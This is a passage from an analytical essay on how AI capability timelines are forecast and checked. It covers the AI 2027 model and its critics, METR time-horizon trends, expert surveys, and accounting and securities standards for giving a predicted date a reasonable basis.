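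Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI forecasts as too speculative is in effect assuming that advanced AI is far away, while someone who avoids all costly commitments is assuming that it may be close. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter either, because it could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, which would call for very different plans.

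*The practical value of flawed models* mostly takes this side. Its author admires titotal's technical work, and had independently set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. But the author thinks titotal is much too confident about the philosophical conclusion.

Lifland is right that people have to make some assumption about when advanced AI will arrive. But that doesn't mean they should adopt the median of the least bad model, because even the best available model can be too weak to support a particular year. The forecasters seem to have thought so too, since they adjusted the model's results. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, two years later than his preferred method gave, and Jurkovic and FutureSearch each added a year.

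The April model was more useful for finding out what the date depends on. Once it was written down, critics could show that a 10% figure had no source and that a line of code was wrong, where before they could only have said that 2027 seemed too soon. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, writes that the way to get critiques this good is to post the wrong answer at length and then listen. Strawman drew criticism in a similar way, but it was written to be attacked, while Lifland and Jurkovic believed the forecast they were offering.

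### What changed in December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced the April model with a new one at the end of 2025. The new model covers three stages: AI takes over coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself without needing human researchers. The project still dates the first stage by extending METR's trend to a chosen threshold.

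The main change to the curve is that the horizon now depends on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Each doubling of the horizon requires an increase in effective compute, and in the median case each increase is 8% smaller than the one before. If companies run short of chips, money or staff, effective compute grows more slowly and the forecast dates get later, even on a superexponential curve. The April model allowed for this only crudely, by halving the pace of progress from about 2028 or 2029. Users of the new model can also choose an exponential curve or one that slows down.

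With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, almost five years later than the April model's superexponential case. The AI Futures Project breaks the difference down roughly as follows:

- two years because AI helps research less before it can do all the coding
- one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
- one year because experiments also need computing power, which the April model ignored
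- one year from other changed estimates, including about seven months because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected

Nearly all of this comes from rethinking the problem and very little from new measurements. The curve contributed little because both versions are superexponential, but it can still decide the year. When Kokotajlo switched the new model to an exponential curve and kept his other inputs, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

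### Which assumptions have gained support

The 4.5-month doubling time has held up well. The longest 80% time horizon METR measured rose from 15 minutes to 3.1 hours in about 14 months, doubling roughly every 3.9 months, although METR changed its tasks during that period. A forecast using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would have been much too low.

The same measurements do not support the 10% rule. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon should have taken about 14 months to reach 3.1 hours under the rule, and about 16 months if the doubling time stayed constant. It took about 14 months, but a constant doubling time of 3.9 months, well inside the original range, fits that equally well. Kokotajlo himself leaned against treating the faster growth since 2024 as evidence of superexponential growth. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including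 ones he would not expect to follow such a curve, and companies had just begun to spend far more on a kind of training they could not keep expanding at that rate.

The early research speed-up has lost support. In titotal's table, the April model's superexponential case reaches 250 hours by mid-2026, but the actual figure in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The forecast came from a single run with Jurkovic's median inputs and included the bug, but it was about 80 times too high. METR's later finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that some acceleration is real. It could come from AI doing research, from more computing power or from doublings becoming easier, and each cause implies something different for 2028.

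The two main curves will separate more clearly over the next few doublings. Counting from March 2025, the 10% rule puts a 250-hour horizon in August 2027, and steady doubling puts it in December 2028. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that the cost of such long tasks would make METR more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027. He thought nobody would then be able to tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or still doubling at a steady pace.

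## Dating a milestone from expert judgement

If METR stopped measuring time horizons, forecasters would need another way to estimate when AI systems will run long research projects. Many other milestones have never had a trend to extend. The usual alternative is to ask experts and combine their answers into an estimated year.

### Ways of asking

A survey is the simplest method. Researchers send the same questions to many people, who answer once and on their own. This keeps the answers independent, but a busy respondent may spend only a minute on a question about the next 50 years, and researchers often don't ask for reasons.

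In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read the reasons for each other's answers, and then revise their own. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how 272 experts did this over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They rated risks, but the same method would work for dating milestones in a roadmap. Suppose one engineer dates a milestone to 2029, and another, who has allowed ten years for building power stations, dates it to 2045. The first may have forgotten about electricity, or may know why it won't be a problem. Reading each other's reasons should leave both better informed for the next round.

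The final dates in a Delphi study will be less independent than the first-round answers. If everyone moves towards the most persuasive person and that person is wrong, the final dates will be close together but wrong, so a Delphi report should include the first-round answers. Experts don't always converge, though. When the 272 experts named their top three concerns, only 26.8% listed the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks.

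Organisers can also reward forecasters for accuracy, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a four-month tournament in 2022, which Hadshar describes. Its 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

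On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it when there is news. The platform combines the forecasts and scores the forecasters once the answer is known. Scoring a question about 2045 means waiting many years, so a forecaster's record has to come from questions that resolve sooner.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the expected wait for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) uses the median answers people typed in, before anyone fitted curves to them.

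| Chance | "In how many years will the chance be this high?" | "What is the chance after this many years?" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

People who were asked directly about 20 years gave a median chance of 30%, not 50%. The researchers assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the difference comes from the form rather than from who answered it. Nobody knows the cause, but people may take the years in a question as a hint about what is reasonable.

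A roadmap writer can ask the same person for both a year and a probability. For example, the writer might ask, "By what year is there a 50% chance that AI systems run research projects unaided?" and get the answer 2028. If the same person then puts the chance by the end of 2028 at 25%, the two answers contradict each other, and the writer should ask why before printing either one.

Researchers can also misreport what they asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction for the slow scenario was 28%, which the institute reported as a 28% chance of slow progress. But a predicted share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get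 52% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that she will win. The institute later changed its report to match the question.

The same critic mentions an extreme case from 2023, in which rewording a question about human extinction changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. Wording probably affects dates less than it affects tiny probabilities, but even a twofold change in the estimated time to a milestone would make a year-by-year roadmap unreliable.

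### Turning many answers into one year

Averaging everyone's estimates doesn't work because a few people enter enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median of 70 and a mean of about 784,000.

Grace and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski uses the median instead, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. If three experts put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The one confident expert has a lot of influence on the mean, but the median would still be 10% if that expert had said 11%.

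Adamczewski also pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, partly because other people had mostly quoted the earlier date for tasks. With his choices, the 2023 survey has a median of 2073, which is 26 years later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues gave for tasks using the same survey data.

He would rather not reduce the survey to one year. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many of them don't seem to know how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said "not much".

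### The latest dates

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer edition of the survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table also includes two forecasts from Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026.

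| Who answered | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
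| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |

The institute's date of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which puts the overall chance at about 60% that year, so it passes 50% in roughly 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Summarizing this in a roadmap as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition and makes the date about seven years too early.

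The definitions differ too. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but it doesn't require anyone to have built or sold them. Metaculus's targets are probably narrower than either, which is Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the early dates on forecasting platforms.

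The choice of respondents may affect the forecast date even more than the definition does. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal used to find respondents. At around the same time, 421 people took a forecasting survey from AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. They had mostly heard about it through the site's newsletter and social media posts. The survey used AI Impacts' definition for tasks, and half of the respondents expected machines to meet it by 2030, 12 years earlier than AI Impacts' median.

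Cybernews, a technology news site, ran an even newer but small poll of 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so they can't go into the table as a median date, but they suggest that answers from December 2024 are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

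### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been predicting human-level AI for decades. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions and found that people most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly warn that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when the question is asked.

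Müller and Bostrom's own poll of 170 experts, from 2012 and 2013, gave a similar result. The median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040, about 27 years away. The 2023 survey's date for tasks was 24 years away, AI Impacts' newer date was 18 years away, and the institute's was 24.

This pattern is not constant. The 2016 survey put human-level AI 45 years away, in 2061, and the 2022 survey gave almost the same year, so the expected date did not recede as time passed. A prediction that it is 20 years away can also be correct. But the older predictions show that expertise in AI has not, by itself, made people good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

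Shorter-term forecasts are more useful for judging forecasters because people can check them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise proves little about the forecasters' skill, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

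Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey covers more questions. The survey's 421 respondents predicted the values of various measures at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Known value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
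| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Early respondents saw lower starting scores for some benchmarks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.)

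The benchmark forecasts were good, especially given how much most scores changed within the year. The forecasts about money and public opinion were much worse. Epoch suggests that people had less data to extrapolate from in those areas. Many roadmap entries, such as AI taking over a profession, have the same problem.

We can't tell whose long-range date to believe from how well they forecast one year ahead. Epoch found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at one-year forecasts as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still give dates decades apart because they disagree about how much a high score means.

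More recent panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert forecast of 14% on a hard coding benchmark for 2026. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The newer problems could be harder, so the comparison doesn't prove the forecast was too low, but the gap is large to explain by difficulty alone.

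The institute's spring 2026 panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would finish in August 2027 even at METR's slow long-run pace of 196 days per doubling. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. If they didn't, a short calculation would have moved their date more than two years earlier. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was much closer to the trend.

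### Evidence or prevailing mood

Between 2022 and 2023, the date surveyed researchers predicted for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. If researchers had learned that AI was improving much faster than they thought, we might expect the dates for specific tasks to have moved more. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of those dates were too close to move by 13 years. But the larger shift looks at least partly like a change of mood after the release of ChatGPT. That mood may have been right, but a roadmap writer still shouldn't count it as a measurement.

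Stated reasons make it easier to tell the difference because other people can check them. A bare "2035" from a famous researcher gives them no reasoning to check. Epoch could see that many respondents had underestimated revenue because they assumed it would double or triple in a year, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Some forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible, apparently without considering that there was a maximum. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of such explanations from the institute's panel.

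*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case of forecasters who are not independent. The researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers a question from Grace and colleagues' survey, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. They warn that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. If so, counting the models as 241 extra experts would mean counting the old polls again.

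A researcher who has seen "2047" in a dozen articles may answer 2045 without thinking about it any further. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting first answers before any discussion and asking what each person based theirs on. If 40 out of 50 mention the same graph, the group's date depends mostly on that graph, and a roadmap writer would do better to examine it directly.

The best support for a panel's date is a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. A superforecaster's success with elections is some evidence of careful thinking, but success in predicting what AI agents could do a year later is much better evidence for a roadmap of AI agents. Nobody yet has a record of forecasting AI 20 years ahead with today's methods, so a judgement-based date for the 2040s should have a wide interval even when the panel is excellent.

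### Dates from company leaders

Leaders of AI companies often give earlier dates than anyone on these panels. Karger and colleagues write that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The leaders could be right, since they see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. The recent panels have also been too cautious. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more sceptical about explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or people who already believe in fast progress may be more likely to take jobs there.

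But leaders also have reasons to name an early date. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which makes managing investors' expectations crucial. He was explaining why the companies would release their best models, but investors presumably care about dates as well. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". An early date can also attract staff, or persuade a government to act. But companies also have a reason to avoid early dates, since talk of imminent danger may bring unwanted regulation.

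A leader's date needs more support than a panelist's, because a panelist gains nothing from impressing investors. This isn't evidence that any particular leader has given a date without believing it. A roadmap writer can look for support in the leader's earlier predictions, since some of those dates will have passed.

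## Testing whether a date has a reasonable basis

Company leaders make predictions about profits as well as AI, and investors have lost money by relying on these predictions. Accountants and financial regulators therefore had to decide when a prediction has enough support to be published. Their rules concern the support that existed at the time, not whether the prediction later comes true.

### What accountants and regulators require

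The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants in many countries follow. Its *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2021) includes ISAE 3400, a standard on predictions about a company's finances that distinguishes forecasts from projections. A forecast uses best-estimate assumptions about events that "management expects to take place" and about what management expects to do. A projection includes some hypothetical assumptions about things "not necessarily expected to take place", to show what would follow from them. American accountants use the terms in much the same way.

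In a roadmap, an entry that the writer expects to come true is a forecast, and a scenario is a projection. Suppose a bakery has sold about 5% more bread each year and expects to do so again. Its sales figure for next year is a forecast. If it also estimates its profits with a second shop that it may never open, that estimate is a projection.

An auditor needs evidence for best-estimate assumptions, and checks the company's past results and whether it has the capacity to carry out its plans. Hypothetical assumptions need no evidence, but they must not be clearly unrealistic, and the company has to account for their consequences. If it assumes more sales than its factory can supply, it has to include the cost of more capacity. The auditor never vouches for the outcome. In a favourable report on a forecast, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the assumptions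 lack a reasonable basis, and warns that actual results are likely to differ.

American securities rules use the same phrase. In *Subpart 229.1*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encourages companies to publish "projections of future economic performance that have a reasonable basis". A new business can meet this standard, because a company doesn't always need a history of operations or of making projections. But the SEC wants projections without such a history to be "clearly distinguished" from the rest, a requirement that the law firm Dorsey dates to January 2024.

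A separate rule, the SEC's *17 CFR § 230.175* (2024), protects companies from fraud claims over statements about the future in their filings. They lose the protection if someone shows that they made a statement "without a reasonable basis" or "other than in good faith", so a sincere belief is not enough. The rule covers "plans and objectives" as well as projections, so a company still needs a reasonable basis for a date it calls a target.

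Australian law treats a prediction as misleading if the person making it "does not have reasonable grounds for making the representation". *Prospective financial information* (2011), guidance from the Australian securities regulator ASIC, quotes this wording. According to AICD's *Implications of the Worley class action on forward looking statements*, the company has to show that it had reasonable grounds when it made the statement. The consumer law in *Misleading representations with respect to future matters* extends the rule to "any future matter". An AI company that promised Australian customers a system to do all their bookkeeping by 2028 might have to show its grounds for that date.

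ASIC takes a list of what counts from a 1999 court case. A company must be able to point to facts or circumstances that:

- existed when it published the statement
- it actually relied on
- are objectively reasonable
- support the statement

It can't just write that "this is the best estimate of the directors". Lawmakers wanted to exclude "genuine but unreasonable beliefs".

The requirement that the company actually relied on the facts is especially useful for roadmaps. A writer who picks 2028 and then finds a trend that reaches the milestone in 2028 didn't base the date on the trend, and may have looked at ten trends and kept the one that matched.

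All three bodies also limit how far ahead a company should predict. IAASB says the period "would not extend beyond the time for which management has a reasonable basis". The owner of a building on a long lease can predict far ahead, but a company with a new product may have to stop after a few months. ASIC says predictions more than two years ahead may need independent or objectively verifiable sources. AI roadmaps often cover five or ten years, even though AI is much more like the new product than the leased building.

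These rules don't cover most AI roadmaps, whose writers have no audited accounts to start from. But the central idea still applies. Anyone who publishes a predicted year should be able to give the grounds for it, and readers shouldn't have to disprove it.

### Tracing the numbers

A roadmap date usually comes from several numbers, and a reader can start by asking where each one came from.

| Source of the number | Example | What to ask |
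|---|---|---|
| Measured | Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon | How large is the error, and on which tasks? |
| Fitted to data | A doubling time of 131 days | Which years does the fit cover? |
| Elicited from people | A survey median of 2047 | What was the question, and how good is their record? |
| Argued for | A longer threshold because real work is messier than a test | Does the argument support this size of change? |
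| Merely chosen | Each doubling taking 10% less time | What happens with another number? |

Even if three of the four numbers in a calculation are measured, a forecaster who chooses the fourth is also choosing the year if that number determines it.

Readers should also look for assumptions that aren't expressed as numbers. ASIC's example is a document that says each share will earn $100 a year by year 14, "on the basis of today's price". The writer has assumed, without saying so, that market conditions will stay the same for 14 years. Similarly, a forecaster who extends an AI trend to 2032 has assumed that companies will keep finding the money, chips and electricity to sustain it.

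### Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one assumption within a defensible range to show how far the date moves. It is best to fix the range before running the test, because a forecaster who has seen the results can easily decide that the inconvenient values weren't defensible. ASIC wants companies that test optimistic values to also test pessimistic ones of similar weight. The IAASB treats failure to disclose the effects of a highly sensitive assumption as grounds for an unfavourable report.

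A date projected from METR's trend depends more on the doubling time than on the required task length. At 131 days per doubling, a month-long horizon was about 16 months away in February 2026. If the tasks had to be twice as long, the extra doubling would add about four months. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would grow by another 16 months. The tasks would have to be about 14 times as long to cause the same delay.

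This is why forecasters can often afford to be vague about a threshold but not about the pace.

### Hindcasts

A hindcast runs the forecasting method on past data to see whether it would have predicted what happened next. The forecaster has to pretend not to know the answer and use only data and methods available at the time.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. A forecaster using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would have predicted a horizon of 3.3 hours a year later, while the 3.5-month doubling time measured since 2024 would have given 10.8 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, close to the forecast from the recent trend. The long-run forecast was below even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 hours.

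That favours recent data, but it is only one test over one year, and METR changed its tasks during that time. It is also weak evidence about 2030, because a method that passes a one-year hindcast can still fail over four years as small errors in the pace accumulate. A fair hindcast for 2030 would start in 2022, when there were far fewer models to fit a trend to.

### Rival methods and missing steps

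A date has better support when two methods with different inputs give similar years. For month-long tasks, METR's trend gave 2027, but the rough calculation from OpenAI's records of real research gave 2029. A roadmap should therefore specify which kind of work its date refers to.

Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". It does to some extent, but the methods are not fully independent, because survey respondents read about the models, and people on forecasting platforms read about both the models and the surveys.

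The step from the measure to the milestone also needs checking, which is easier when it is written out as a claim, such as "A system that completes half of METR's month-long tasks can run a research project." Someone who wouldn't defend that claim shouldn't use the date that depends on it. As with the auditor's question about factory capacity, a roadmap with a million AI researchers in 2029 should include the computing power they would run on and the experiments they would need.

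Finally, a reader can test whether the method could have given another year. The April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* did badly on this test, since its most likely year stayed the same even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. A forecaster can check for this problem by describing data that would have led to 2035. If no plausible data would have done so, the forecast year was built into the method.

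### When every step has to be on time

These tests apply to one date at a time, but a roadmap usually has several that depend on each other. If it has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is 33%, as in the earlier five-step scenario.

Dependence between the steps can change this a lot. If all the steps succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%. If their failures never overlap, it could be zero, because five separate 20% chances of failure add up to 100%. Real roadmaps usually fall between independence and complete dependence, since steps often share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that chips remain plentiful, and each step has a 95% chance of being on time if they do and a 35% chance if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time rises to 58%.

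The shared cause raises the chance that the whole roadmap succeeds, but also the chance that every step fails. All five steps fail about 1 time in 3,000 if they are independent, and about 1 time in 34 if a chip shortage could affect them all.

Delays add up as well. Suppose the five steps happen one after another, and each has an 80% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking three. Adding up the most likely times gives five years, but the median is seven, because there is a 67% chance that at least one step will be late.

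People can misuse this arithmetic to make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. They may also forget that there can be more than one way to complete a step. If a backup has a 50% chance of rescuing each failed step, the chance of completing each step rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of completing all five rises from 33% to 59%. A critic who multiplies probabilities should therefore check that each step is necessary.

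### A four-line roadmap

Here is an invented roadmap, written in late 2026:

- 2027: AI systems complete month-long software tasks with 50% success.
- 2028: An AI laboratory operates without human engineers.
- 2029: AI does most remote office work.
- 2030: Superintelligence arrives.

The 2027 line has a reasonable basis if it refers to tasks like METR's, because the starting horizon is measured and the doubling time is fitted. Two of the three central dates calculated from METR's trend fall in 2027, but the full range runs from mid-2026 to late 2028, and the roadmap should include that range. The alternative calculation from OpenAI's data gives an even later date, which is a reason not to read the line as a claim about real projects.

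The 2028 line has some support, but not enough to justify a single year. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, AI takes over a company's coding in about 2029, but the choice of curve alone can move that date by five years. The step from the 2027 line is also weak, because a system that fails at half of its month-long tasks still needs someone to notice the failures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. A laboratory might also keep its engineers after it could manage without them. "Late 2020s to mid-2030s" would be more defensible, though that range also depends partly on guesses.

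The roadmap has no trend to support its 2029 claim that AI does most remote office work, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. "Does" also means that employers have handed over the work, which takes longer than building a capable system. A panel could supply a date, but AI Digest's respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave central dates 20 years apart, 2030 and (conditionally) 2050, for milestones harder than "most remote office work". An earlier date for office work would make sense, but neither survey supports 2029 in particular. The roadmap most likely gives that year because it has one line per year and this line came third.

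The 2030 line doesn't even define superintelligence. Suppose it means AI that is far better than the best people at every kind of research, and that reaching it after 2028 would take human researchers another 15 years. The date then depends on how much AI speeds up their work:

| Speed of research | Time needed | Date, counting from the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 times as fast | 1.8 years | Late 2030 |
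| 5.5 times as fast | 2.7 years | Late 2031 |
| Twice as fast | 7.5 years | Mid-2036 |

The two higher speeds are Lifland's and Jurkovic's April 2025 estimates. The lowest is close to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, though human engineers were still at work there. The figure of 15 years is invented. Someone could argue for a better one, but no one can measure it yet because no one has seen a laboratory without engineers. The honest version of this line would read, "If research becomes 8.5 times as fast, and 15 years of it remain, superintelligence arrives about two years later."

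The whole roadmap is less likely to be right than any one of its lines. Suppose the 2027 line has a 70% chance of being on time, and the later lines have chances of 25%, 30% and 40% if everything before them is on time. The chance that all four are on time is then 2%. Superintelligence may not need AI to take over office work first, so it would be a mistake to report 2% as its chance of arriving by 2030. If it depends only on the 2027 and 2028 lines, its chance of arriving by then through this route is 7%.

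### A good fit to chosen events

A date can have impressive statistics behind it and still lack a reasonable basis. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) fits a curve to human history and uses it to predict the next great milestone. The curve runs from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to the arrival of AI, which Modis dates to 2023.

Modis collected 128 events and grouped them into 14 milestones. He assumes that all 14 were equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone added multiplied by the time until the next one. Each milestone's complexity is therefore one divided by the number of years until the next. The Internet milestone, dated to 1995, came 28 years before AI, so its complexity is 1 ÷ 28, or 0.036. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 values and reads off 0.035 for AI, the 14th. The method therefore predicts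 the next milestone 1 ÷ 0.035, or about 29 years, after AI, in 2052. A smaller set of 56 major events gives 2050.

The curve appears to fit the data very well, with an R² (a measure of how closely a curve matches the data) of 0.985 out of a possible 1. But the data are a selected set of events. Modis and a colleague supplied one of the lists, and ChatGPT supplied another, which Modis checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, though only a few contributed. Modis acknowledges that the six most recent milestones heavily influence the forecasts, so the long history adds little. A curve with three adjustable numbers can easily match so few influential points.

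The 2050 date is sensitive to the year assigned to AI. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the Internet's score would be 1 ÷ 17, or 0.059, more than two and a half times the score of the milestone before it. Complexity would still appear to be rising steeply, and the next milestone would be due much sooner than 2050. The agreement between 2050 and 2052 is not much reassurance, because the 56 events come from the same set of 128 and go through the same calculation.

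Modis reports that the same method had earlier put the next milestone at around 2033, with AI as one candidate, but he dates AI's arrival ten years before that. The new prediction will be harder to check because he suggests only that the 2050s milestone could be a group of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing.

Modis himself raises the serious objection that recent milestones may seem crowded together because people forget older ones. He answers that people are unlikely to have forgotten the most important events of the past few centuries. That is reasonable, but people can also overrate what is new, and nobody knows yet whether the events of 2023 will look as important as the printing press does now.

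### Good forecasts that failed an audit

An audit can also condemn forecasts that turn out well. In *Global Warming: Forecasts by Scientists Versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007), forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong checked a chapter of that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change against a list of 140 forecasting principles. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and concluded that the panel's procedures had violated 72 of those.

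Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate replied that the panel's projections had already done better than the forecast of no change that Green and Armstrong favoured. Later evidence supported the climate scientists. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten were consistent with the temperatures that followed. It found that 14 were consistent after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

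The audit counted departures from good procedure but gave too little weight to physics. Scientists had long known that carbon dioxide traps heat, and this supported the forecasts more strongly than any procedure could. Merely counting how many of the tests here a date passes could repeat that mistake, because one well-tested mechanism can matter more than several failures, and an arbitrary number can undermine a date that passes every other test.

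AI forecasters can't use the climate scientists' defence, because they have scaling laws but no established theory that predicts how much computing power a system needs to run a laboratory. Until they have one, they depend more on hindcasts and rival methods than climate scientists did.

### Who does the checking

Few people outside the forecasting teams carry out these tests. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting lacks both "resolved forecasts for calibration" and "independent validation of influential models". Checking calibration means seeing whether, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. This requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Some such forecasts exist for benchmark scores a year ahead, but none yet for superintelligence.

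One proposal is to give influential AI forecasting models the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models face. Outsiders would challenge the main assumptions, publish sensitivity tests and keep comparing predictions with results. The proposal also calls for forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. The *AI 2027* forecast got much of its scrutiny only because a few outsiders chose to check it.

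Sarma and colleagues' report also needs checking. They disclose that three AI models did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked it. They write that the framing of a question can move an estimate "by ten to 15 years" under the same definition, but the gap in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 17 years. Human authors make small errors like this too, but a forecaster who uses the figure in a sensitivity test should take it from the survey.

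## Labelling speculative milestones

Only the first of the invented roadmap's four dates had a reasonable basis. The writer could still publish all four, since a weakly supported date gives people something to argue with, but readers need to know which are weak. The chip industry had the same problem and used colour-coding to address part of it.

### White, yellow and red

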